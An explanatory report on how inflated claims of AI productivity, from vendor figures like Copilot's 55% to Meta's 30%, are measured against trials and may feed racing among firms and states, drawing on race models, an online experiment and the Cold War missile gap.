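# How Inflated Claims of AI Productivity Feed Racing Among Firms and States

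## What a productivity claim measures and why rivals react to it

A claim about AI productivity is a statement of how much more a worker, company or country produces because of artificial intelligence. Software vendors, executives, AI laboratories and governments all publish such figures, and many exceed the gains found in controlled studies. A claim is inflated when the stated gain is larger than the best evidence at the time could support, even if the gain later arrives. Competitors act on inflated claims. A company that thinks its rivals have doubled their output may buy tools it has not tested or reduce its checks. Politicians use similar figures to argue that their country must not fall behind.

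In January 2026, Susan Li, the chief financial officer of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. According to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li attributed most of the rise to "agentic coding", in which an AI system writes and edits code over many steps with little supervision. She said the heaviest users of the tools had raised their output by 80% in a year. She did not define output when giving these figures, so it is unclear what they measure.

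Meta's engineers may have been finishing the same tasks faster, writing more code, or having AI write a larger share of it. The software may have become more valuable or cheaper to make, or the company more profitable. Any of these could be true without the others, and the best data on software show large gaps between them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who took up AI tools with a similar developer a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months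 did not.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern inside companies. Across 718 firms, adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. The extra code piled up at review, where colleagues took longer, left more comments and sent more of it back. Neither study assigned AI at random, so some of the difference may come from who adopts it and when. Still, both studies are evidence against assuming that "30% more output" means 30% more product.

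### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or group's output, compared with the same people working without it. An uplift of 1.3 is a gain of 30%. When AI changes what people choose to do, the uplift depends on which tasks are compared. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more their whole output is worth once they have rearranged their time.

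METR's example is a software engineer who works an eight-hour day and writes four documents and four pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests. Suppose a day's work is worth the square root of the product of the two counts, so that more of one is worth less without more of the other.

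| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 4 documents and 4 pull requests: 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with it | 33% |
| Uplift in value | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 4 documents and 8 pull requests: 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with it | 50% |

The order would be the same with other numbers. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old even mix and done a third more of everything. The engineer would switch to a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so the gain in value is at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but preferred the even mix because it was worth more. The original output was therefore worth more than the two-thirds of the new output that the new-task calculation assumes, so the gain in value is at most 50%.

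*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the general version. Let t₀ and t₁ be the time each task takes before and after AI, and x₀ and x₁ the number of each task the person does. Uplift on old tasks is Σt₀x₀ ÷ Σt₁x₀, and uplift on new tasks is Σt₀x₁ ÷ Σt₁x₁. Uplift in value lies between the two if doubling every task doubles the value and people divide their time to get the most value. This is an old result from the economics of price indices, with hours in place of money. The second condition is strong, because people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and METR notes that mistakes about this could reverse the order.

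When AI greatly changes how long a task takes, the measures give very different results. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same arithmetic gives 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. In the extreme case, people do things they would never have done before because they took too long, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but the author had built essentially no such apps before, which suggests they were not worth much. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value without limit.

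Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who then spends 1% of their income on gold objects would have needed about twice the income to buy the same things at the old price, but nobody would say their standard of living had doubled. Similarly, a worker who spends five minutes a day on AI literature reviews that would once have taken eight hours appears to do sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day.

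So a speed-up on some tasks does not by itself determine the overall gain. Suppose AI makes a person five times faster at work that used to fill a tenth of their time. By Cunningham's figures, total output rises by 8.7% if the rest of the work has to keep pace, by 17.5% if the person divides their time as before, and by 40% if the faster work can easily replace the slower work. Many published claims give speed uplift, which is how much faster people finish the tasks they now do with AI, without distinguishing it from value uplift, so readers can confuse the two.

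### What each kind of evidence can miss

Randomised trials are the best evidence of whether AI caused a gain, followed by usage logs and then self-reports. Company accounts and national statistics can hardly isolate AI's contribution, but they are the best source on whether a gain turned into money.

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the most common. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording of the question. The choice of question alone can inflate a headline by half or more. There is also reason to doubt the answers, since developers in METR's first trial, in early 2025, overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the survey put their gain in value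 at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be people with strong views about AI.

Usage logs avoid relying on people's memory, but they cover only the work that people bring to AI. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI to do the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times, and the researcher treats them as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and sits in meetings for the other half has an overall uplift of only 2.5 times. The transcripts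 also contained many "Cadillac tasks", which people would not otherwise have done. In a sample from one staff member, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

Counts of code have similar weaknesses, though they have some value. The AI laboratory Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree.

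In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so a difference in results can be attributed to AI. But trials can leave out some people and tasks. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and METR thinks its estimate is probably too low as a result (METR, 2026). Trials that assign one task at a time also miss people who run several agents at once. Trials are also slow, which matters when the tools change every few months. Self-reports and logs tend to overstate AI's effect on productivity, while trials now probably understate it for the heaviest users.

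Company accounts are a poor test of a productivity claim because they cover everything the company does. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that revenue rose 28% on the year and expenses rose 55%, partly because of payments to outside AI providers. Operating income fell 8%, but would have risen 9% without legal charges and severance pay. These results neither confirm nor refute the 30% figure, because advertisers' demand, lawsuits and data centres affect Meta's profit far more than how much an engineer gets done in a day.

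National statistics have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a real gain among programmers could be too small to see in the national average. The statistics are still a useful check on the most extreme claims. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while GDP growth remains modest, and suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain the gap.

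### Who gains from a high figure

Vendors have the most obvious motive, since customers will pay more for a tool they think doubles output than for one that saves a few minutes. Executives have to defend their spending. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) described Meta as under pressure to justify its AI budget when Li gave the 30% figure. The company expected that its capital spending could nearly double, to $135 billion. AI laboratories sell tools and also raise money on the prospect that AI will speed up their own research. A high figure helps with both, although it may also bring closer scrutiny from regulators. A minister who expects large savings from AI can promise better services without higher taxes.

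Some of the same people benefit from a low figure when the subject is jobs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Morgan Stanley, filed in roughly the first year and none ticked it, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The National Law Review observed that either AI played no part in these layoffs or the companies are not reporting it. The filings don't show which is true, but an employer has little to gain from ticking the box.

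A motive to give a high figure does not make the figure false. Meta had good reason to give a high one, but its 30% is still below what the median worker in METR's survey claimed.

### What a claim changes for a rival

Racing dynamics arise when each competitor moves faster, or takes more risk, because it expects its rivals to do so. A productivity claim can feed them by changing what a competitor believes about how much it could gain, how far ahead a rival is, or what it would lose by waiting. Some claims affect all three beliefs. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026) reported that Levie, who runs a business software company, thinks teams that rebuild their work around AI could produce up to ten times as much. The headline added that early adopters were pulling ahead.

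Even a tenfold gain in output is, by itself, a poor reason to hurry. If the tools are on general sale, a company can wait for next year's version, which may be better and cheaper. Early adopters' claims make waiting harder because the company starts comparing itself with a competitor. It may speed up, or give up if the lead looks hopeless, a choice that formal models of races examine further. How much a company loses by waiting depends on whether it can catch up later by buying the same tools. It loses a lot if the gain comes from years of practice in reorganising work, but little if others can copy the method in a few months. An output figure doesn't show which is true, yet this is probably what a hesitant manager most needs to know. Without it, the manager is left with adoption pressure, a push to use AI because others seem to be gaining from it, when the company has measured no gain of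 its own.

Misreading the measure makes the pressure worse. Suppose a company hears that a rival's engineers produce 30% more and assumes the rival has a 30% lead in finished products, when the figure counts code. On Chen and Stratton's estimates, the real lead would be at most 12%, so the company has overstated it by a factor of at least 2.5. The work between code and finished product is largely human review, which is also a safeguard, meaning a check that takes time or money and lowers risk. For a company that wants the whole 30% to reach its customers, this review is the obvious thing to cut.

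Accurate claims can also feed a race. If AI really does make a rival much more productive, hurrying may be the sensible response. Showing that competitors sped up after an inflated claim therefore doesn't show that the inflation caused it. Their response has to be compared with what they would have done had they heard the best evidence available at the time. The exaggeration accounts only for the extra haste or dropped checks that a correct figure would not have produced. Competitors often had other reasons to hurry. Meta itself was already racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic after its models fell behind in 2025, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*.

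## How mistaken beliefs change a race: models, an experiment and the missile gap

An exaggerated figure can make a competitor hurry, give up or do nothing, depending on where the two sides then appear to stand in the race. Game theorists have studied this for technology races in general, usually with advanced AI or weapons in mind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they say the model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Much of the later work builds on this model.

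### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability, c, which is how good it is at building the technology. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

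Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must go just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it stays out of the contest, the leader wins and the second team can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without inviting a challenge, so it chooses:

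s = Δ/e, or full safety (s = 1) if Δ/e is above 1

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The leader always wins, but the closer the second team is, the fewer precautions the leader can take.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' beliefs about each other are true. The following example applies their model but is not one of their results. Suppose the leader's real gap is 0.4, but the second team publishes an inflated productivity figure and the leader comes to think the gap is only 0.1. The leader then bases its safety level on a gap of 0.1.

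| Enmity | Gap the leader believes in | Safety level it chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 (the truth) | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 (after the claim) | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.4 (the truth) | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 (after the claim) | 0.1 | 90% |

The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, since it would have won anyway. The second team also loses, because a disaster hurts everyone. With enmity at 0.5, its expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. A team that cared only about this race would therefore have no reason to make such a claim. Those who do exaggerate usually have another audience, such as customers, investors or voters. The claim also has no effect when enmity is 0.1 or below, because the leader would then take full precautions whichever gap it believed in.

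A true gap of 0.1 would be just as dangerous as a false one. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% risk of disaster in that case and 67% when both teams know both capabilities. So correcting an inflated claim reduces the risk only if the accurate claim shows a wider gap between the teams.

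### When a claim provokes, discourages or leads to a gamble

In that model the best score wins every time, which is rarely true of real competition. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state's performance, k, is again its capability minus its safety level. The probability that the first state wins is

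exp(mk₁) ÷ [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead in performance counts. If a state leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the formula for the leader's safety becomes the one above.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning a rival's capability can lower or raise the risk. If the two sides discover that they are far apart, they compete less. If they discover that they are close, they cut safety sharply in order to win. The increase in risk outweighs the reduction only when decisiveness is high. In one case they plot, once decisiveness (m) passes 6, the race is more dangerous when the sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

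This probably makes inflated claims less dangerous among ordinary companies than among AI laboratories or states. A software company that gets slightly more done than its rivals does not usually take the whole market. But a laboratory may think that whoever builds a certain system first will keep the lead for good, which would make a small edge worth a lot of risk to it.

Teams in these two models cannot wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines states that can, and when they deploy a technology before learning how to make it less risky. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the state behind is fairly close, it cuts corners and gambles on winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This seems to contradict the first model,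 in which a close race is the most dangerous. The difference is probably because a state that has drawn level, and can expect to learn more, has a decent chance of winning without a gamble.

None of the three models includes a competitor that lies, so their implications for inflated claims have to be inferred from how they treat true information. A claim provokes a competitor when it makes the race look closer than it is, a small edge seems to decide the outcome, and losing would be damaging. It discourages a competitor when the gap looks too wide to close even by cutting corners, or when coming second is tolerable, as it is for a company that can buy the same tools later. A competitor gambles when it is hostile enough and thinks it is too far behind to win by being careful but close enough that a risky attempt might work.

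A larger exaggeration therefore does not always have a larger effect. If a laggard exaggerates a little, the leader may drop some precautions. If the laggard exaggerates enough to seem well ahead, the real leader may gamble, and if the laggard seems out of reach, the real leader may give up a race it was winning. The same headline could also affect companies differently, depending on how strong each thinks it is.

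### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment with 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing another to develop a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

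Players earned points worth £2 per 100. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

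These rules make a little recklessness very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright and can expect about 99. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The share was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The 10% group, which was added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the 90% group was no more careful. Participants' appetite for risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often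 they chose Unsafe.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. At the upper end, that would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The result in the title, that players who were behind took more risks, is weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers also ran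 the type of model they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and there the effects of the opponent's last choice and of being behind both just missed significance.

The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to what a rival does, but only suggestive evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. We can infer little from it about firms, because the players were individuals competing for a couple of pounds in a race of about ten rounds, while a company has a board, regulators and a reputation to consider. Each player's risk fell only on that player, whereas a company's failure can also harm its customers or the public. Every pair also faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival.

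An even bigger limit for this topic is that players could not make inflated claims. Each player saw the other's real choices, progress and accumulated risk on the screen. If people copy the risks they see a rival take, they may also copy risks that a rival only claims to take, but the experiment did not test this.

### The missile gap

The Cold War provides a real case of a country misjudging its rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power", according to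 the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

Many Americans believed in the missile gap. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* predicted about 100 Soviet missiles against 72 American ones by mid-1961, and 400–500 against 200–250 two years later. The secret estimates varied widely. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, that in 1960 the US Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The CIA's figure lay in between. There was little evidence for any of these numbers beyond a few test flights and rough guesses at what Soviet factories could produce.

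The public also compared the estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with the number the United States planned to build, as the Arms Control Association explains. The Pentagon didn't begin to give figures for what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960. A company makes a similar mistake when it hears how much code a rival writes and takes it for finished products.

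Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the missile gap existed. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Analysts still needed another year to show that the suspected missiles were not there, because they had to cover almost every possible launch site.

In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, according to the declassified text of the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50. Writers often say instead that American intelligence counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs that year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* takes this from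 the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who compared the four with about forty American missiles. Historians such as Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, now accept four as the true number. Whether the Soviet Union had four or 10 to 25, the United States had been ahead.

By then the belief had already had much of its effect on American weapons programmes. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack at the same time. At the height of the scare, Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* urged the government to push ahead with two newer missiles, Minuteman and Polaris, as fast as money allowed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the rush hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the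 Missile Gap Controversy* reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said on a secret White House recording that the myth "did great harm".

It is harder to say how much of this the exaggeration caused. The Soviet missile test and Sputnik were real, and would have alarmed Washington without any boasting. The largest part of the build-up also came after the correction. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. American analysts still expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and to want several hundred eventually. The false gap probably explains the early rush better than it does the final number of missiles. These sources also mostly describe a faster and larger build-up, and contain much less on whether engineers dropped safety checks, the subject of the models.

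Several groups gained from the belief. The Air Force, which gave the highest estimates, stood to receive more of the defence budget. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the supposed gap against the Republican administration in the very close election of 1960. Kennedy had heard lower figures from administration officials but chose the Air Force's, contrary to the common claim that he was uninformed. According to the National Park Service, the administration could not publish its evidence without revealing how it spied. The Arms Control Association is careful about motives, and the belief can be explained without assuming that anyone in Washington lied. Each group could prefer the estimate that suited it because nobody could yet prove it wrong.

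Khrushchev gained prestige for a few years, but the strategy failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders hoped the United States would see itself as far behind, stay out of the race and give way in foreign policy. Instead, the strategy provoked the United States into racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame this partly on secrecy, and suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its strength. This seems doubtful, because the two countries were bitter enemies and the United States had the money and engineers to catch up. Even a proven Soviet lead would probably have provoked it.

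An exaggerated claim about AI may be harder to correct than one about missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rival states are likely to disagree about who is ahead. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake and that other countries could spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. A company can test a tool that is on sale and measure its own gain, but it cannot check the speed-ups that AI laboratories report for their own research in the same way.

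## Coding assistants: vendor figures and randomised trials

Coding assistants are a good place to test productivity claims because anyone can buy one and compare work done with and without it. In June 2022, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, publicly released Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Within three months GitHub was telling customers that Copilot made programmers 55% faster, and the figure was still on its product page in 2024.

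### From one small task to a general claim

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment behind the figure. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, one at Microsoft and one at MIT. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and randomly chose 45 to have Copilot. Each programmer had to write a small JavaScript web server that passed 12 automatic tests. The instructions called it a "toy" server, and it only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, without handling network traffic. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

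Thirty-five programmers in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot users needed 55.8% less time. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%. Peng and colleagues cautioned that the gain might differ for other tasks and languages, and that they had not studied collaboration on large projects or examined code quality.

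Most of these qualifications disappeared as the figure spread. GitHub's *Research*, a blog post from September 2022, described the task and gave the interval, though GitHub also wrote that it had designed its tests around typical tasks in a developer's day. In October 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that Copilot was "increasing developer productivity by up to 55%", without mentioning the web server (Microsoft, 2023). By May 2024 GitHub was promising on its product page that programmers would be "up to 55% more productive at writing code without sacrifice to quality". The promise about quality cannot have come from this experiment, although GitHub may have based it on other research.

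*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) made a much larger claim, projecting that AI coding tools could add more than $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030. Dohmke worked at GitHub, and the other two at Harvard Business School and Keystone.AI. The paper cited the 55.8% result and also presented new data, in which 934,533 users accepted nearly 30% of Copilot's suggestions. The three researchers took this as a sign of higher productivity, but they relied on surveys in which programmers who accepted more suggestions also felt more productive, rather than on a measured gain.

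"55% more productive" understates the result for the toy server. Someone who needs 55.8% less time works 2.26 times as fast, a gain of 126%. But Nadella and GitHub inflated the scope of the result by turning a finding about one small program into a claim about developers' productivity in general. The words "up to" also made the claim hard to refute, since a single case is enough to make it true.

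On the same call, Nadella reported that Copilot had more than a million paying users and that 37,000 organisations subscribed, 40% more than a quarter earlier. Programmers could also try Copilot for themselves, so it is unclear how much the 55% figure contributed to its adoption.

### The same tool in ordinary jobs

Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer tested Copilot on their own staff between September 2022 and the end of 2023. Microsoft and Accenture randomly assigned which developers could use it, while the manufacturer randomised which teams got it first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that using Copilot raised their weekly completed pull requests by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about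 6% to 46%.

The estimates for single companies were even less precise, at 27% for Microsoft, 18% for Accenture and 54% for the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. A rough estimate from that experiment was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very large margin of error. Including the abandoned experiment would lower the combined gain to 21%.

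At first sight 26% is about half of 55.8%, but the real gap is wider, because one figure is a cut in time and the other a rise in output. In the same units, the toy server gives a gain of 126% and the companies a gain of 26%. Part of the gap probably comes from how developers spend their week. Suppose Copilot cuts coding time by 55.8% and does nothing for planning, meetings or review. If coding makes up a share f of the work, output rises by a factor of

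1 ÷ (1 − 0.558f)

When f is 0.37, this comes to 1.26. Both figures could therefore be right about the same tool if coding took up a little over a third of the developers' time.

There are also reasons to think Copilot sped up coding less at work than in the experiment. A toy server is a common exercise that a programmer can write from scratch, whereas an employee has to fit new code into a large existing program and get colleagues to approve it. Even for a set task, 55.8% was high. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, developers with AI were about 21% faster. The 26% could also be too high, because pull requests have no fixed size. If Copilot led developers to split their work into smaller pieces, the count would rise without more work getting done.

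At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access to the tool signed up in the first two weeks, and across the three companies 30% to 40% never tried it. The 26% applies to developers who took up the offer, so a company that bought a licence for everyone would have seen a smaller average gain. Yet Cui and colleagues also report that Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for Copilot before the company had a finished comparison to show them.

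### A trial with experienced open-source developers

Microsoft or GitHub employees were among the researchers in both sets of Copilot experiments. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, lists METR's early-2025 trial, which had the opposite result, as the first independent randomised trial in its collection.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Because the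 tasks were already defined, developers using AI could not inflate the number of tasks completed by splitting their work into smaller ones. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers defined the effect as

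S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. The estimate was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the researchers adjusted for this.

Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Thirty-four economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they took about 119 minutes and thought they had taken 80.

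Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had. This evidence is only suggestive, because 16 people are too few to test so many explanations, but it fits the Copilot trials, in which less experienced developers gained more.

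The gap between programmers' estimates and measured results has been studied less than the slowdown, and programmers do not always overestimate the benefit. In the toy-server experiment, programmers with Copilot estimated on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%, far less than the measured gain. Peng and colleagues showed the programmers without Copilot a one-minute video about it and asked them a similar question. Their average answer was also 35%, so both groups may have been reporting what they expected of such a tool.

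### Why the follow-up trial probably understates the gain

In August 2025, METR began another trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone are consistent with AI making no difference.

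METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than its estimates, because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it were the most likely to decline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made declining easier. Many participants held back some tasks, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

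A made-up example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 70% on the other five, so doing all ten with AI takes six hours, a saving of 40%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is 27%. Even if the trial measured those seven perfectly, its estimate would be about a third too low.

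Some developers also did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longer ones, the average time without AI would look shorter than it really was. Developers who used agents often did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

The direction of the overall bias seems fairly clear, but its size does not. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the bias. Also, the developers who held tasks back did so because they thought AI would save them a lot of time, and developers in the earlier trial had been badly wrong about that.

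### How both sides can misuse the 19% figure

Sceptics misuse the 19% figure when they cite it as proof that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues warned against this from the start. They thought their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or for people working in unfamiliar code, and they expected better tools to help even developers like those in the trial. The figure is even weaker evidence against claims about the tools of late 2026, since within months of the trial METR itself came to believe that AI was speeding up experienced developers.

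The tools probably improved a great deal, but the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is weak evidence of how much. An enthusiast can misuse the two figures by announcing a swing of 37 points within a year. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, for a third of the pay and with tasks they had partly chosen to suit the trial. The two confidence intervals also overlap, between 2% and 9% more time.

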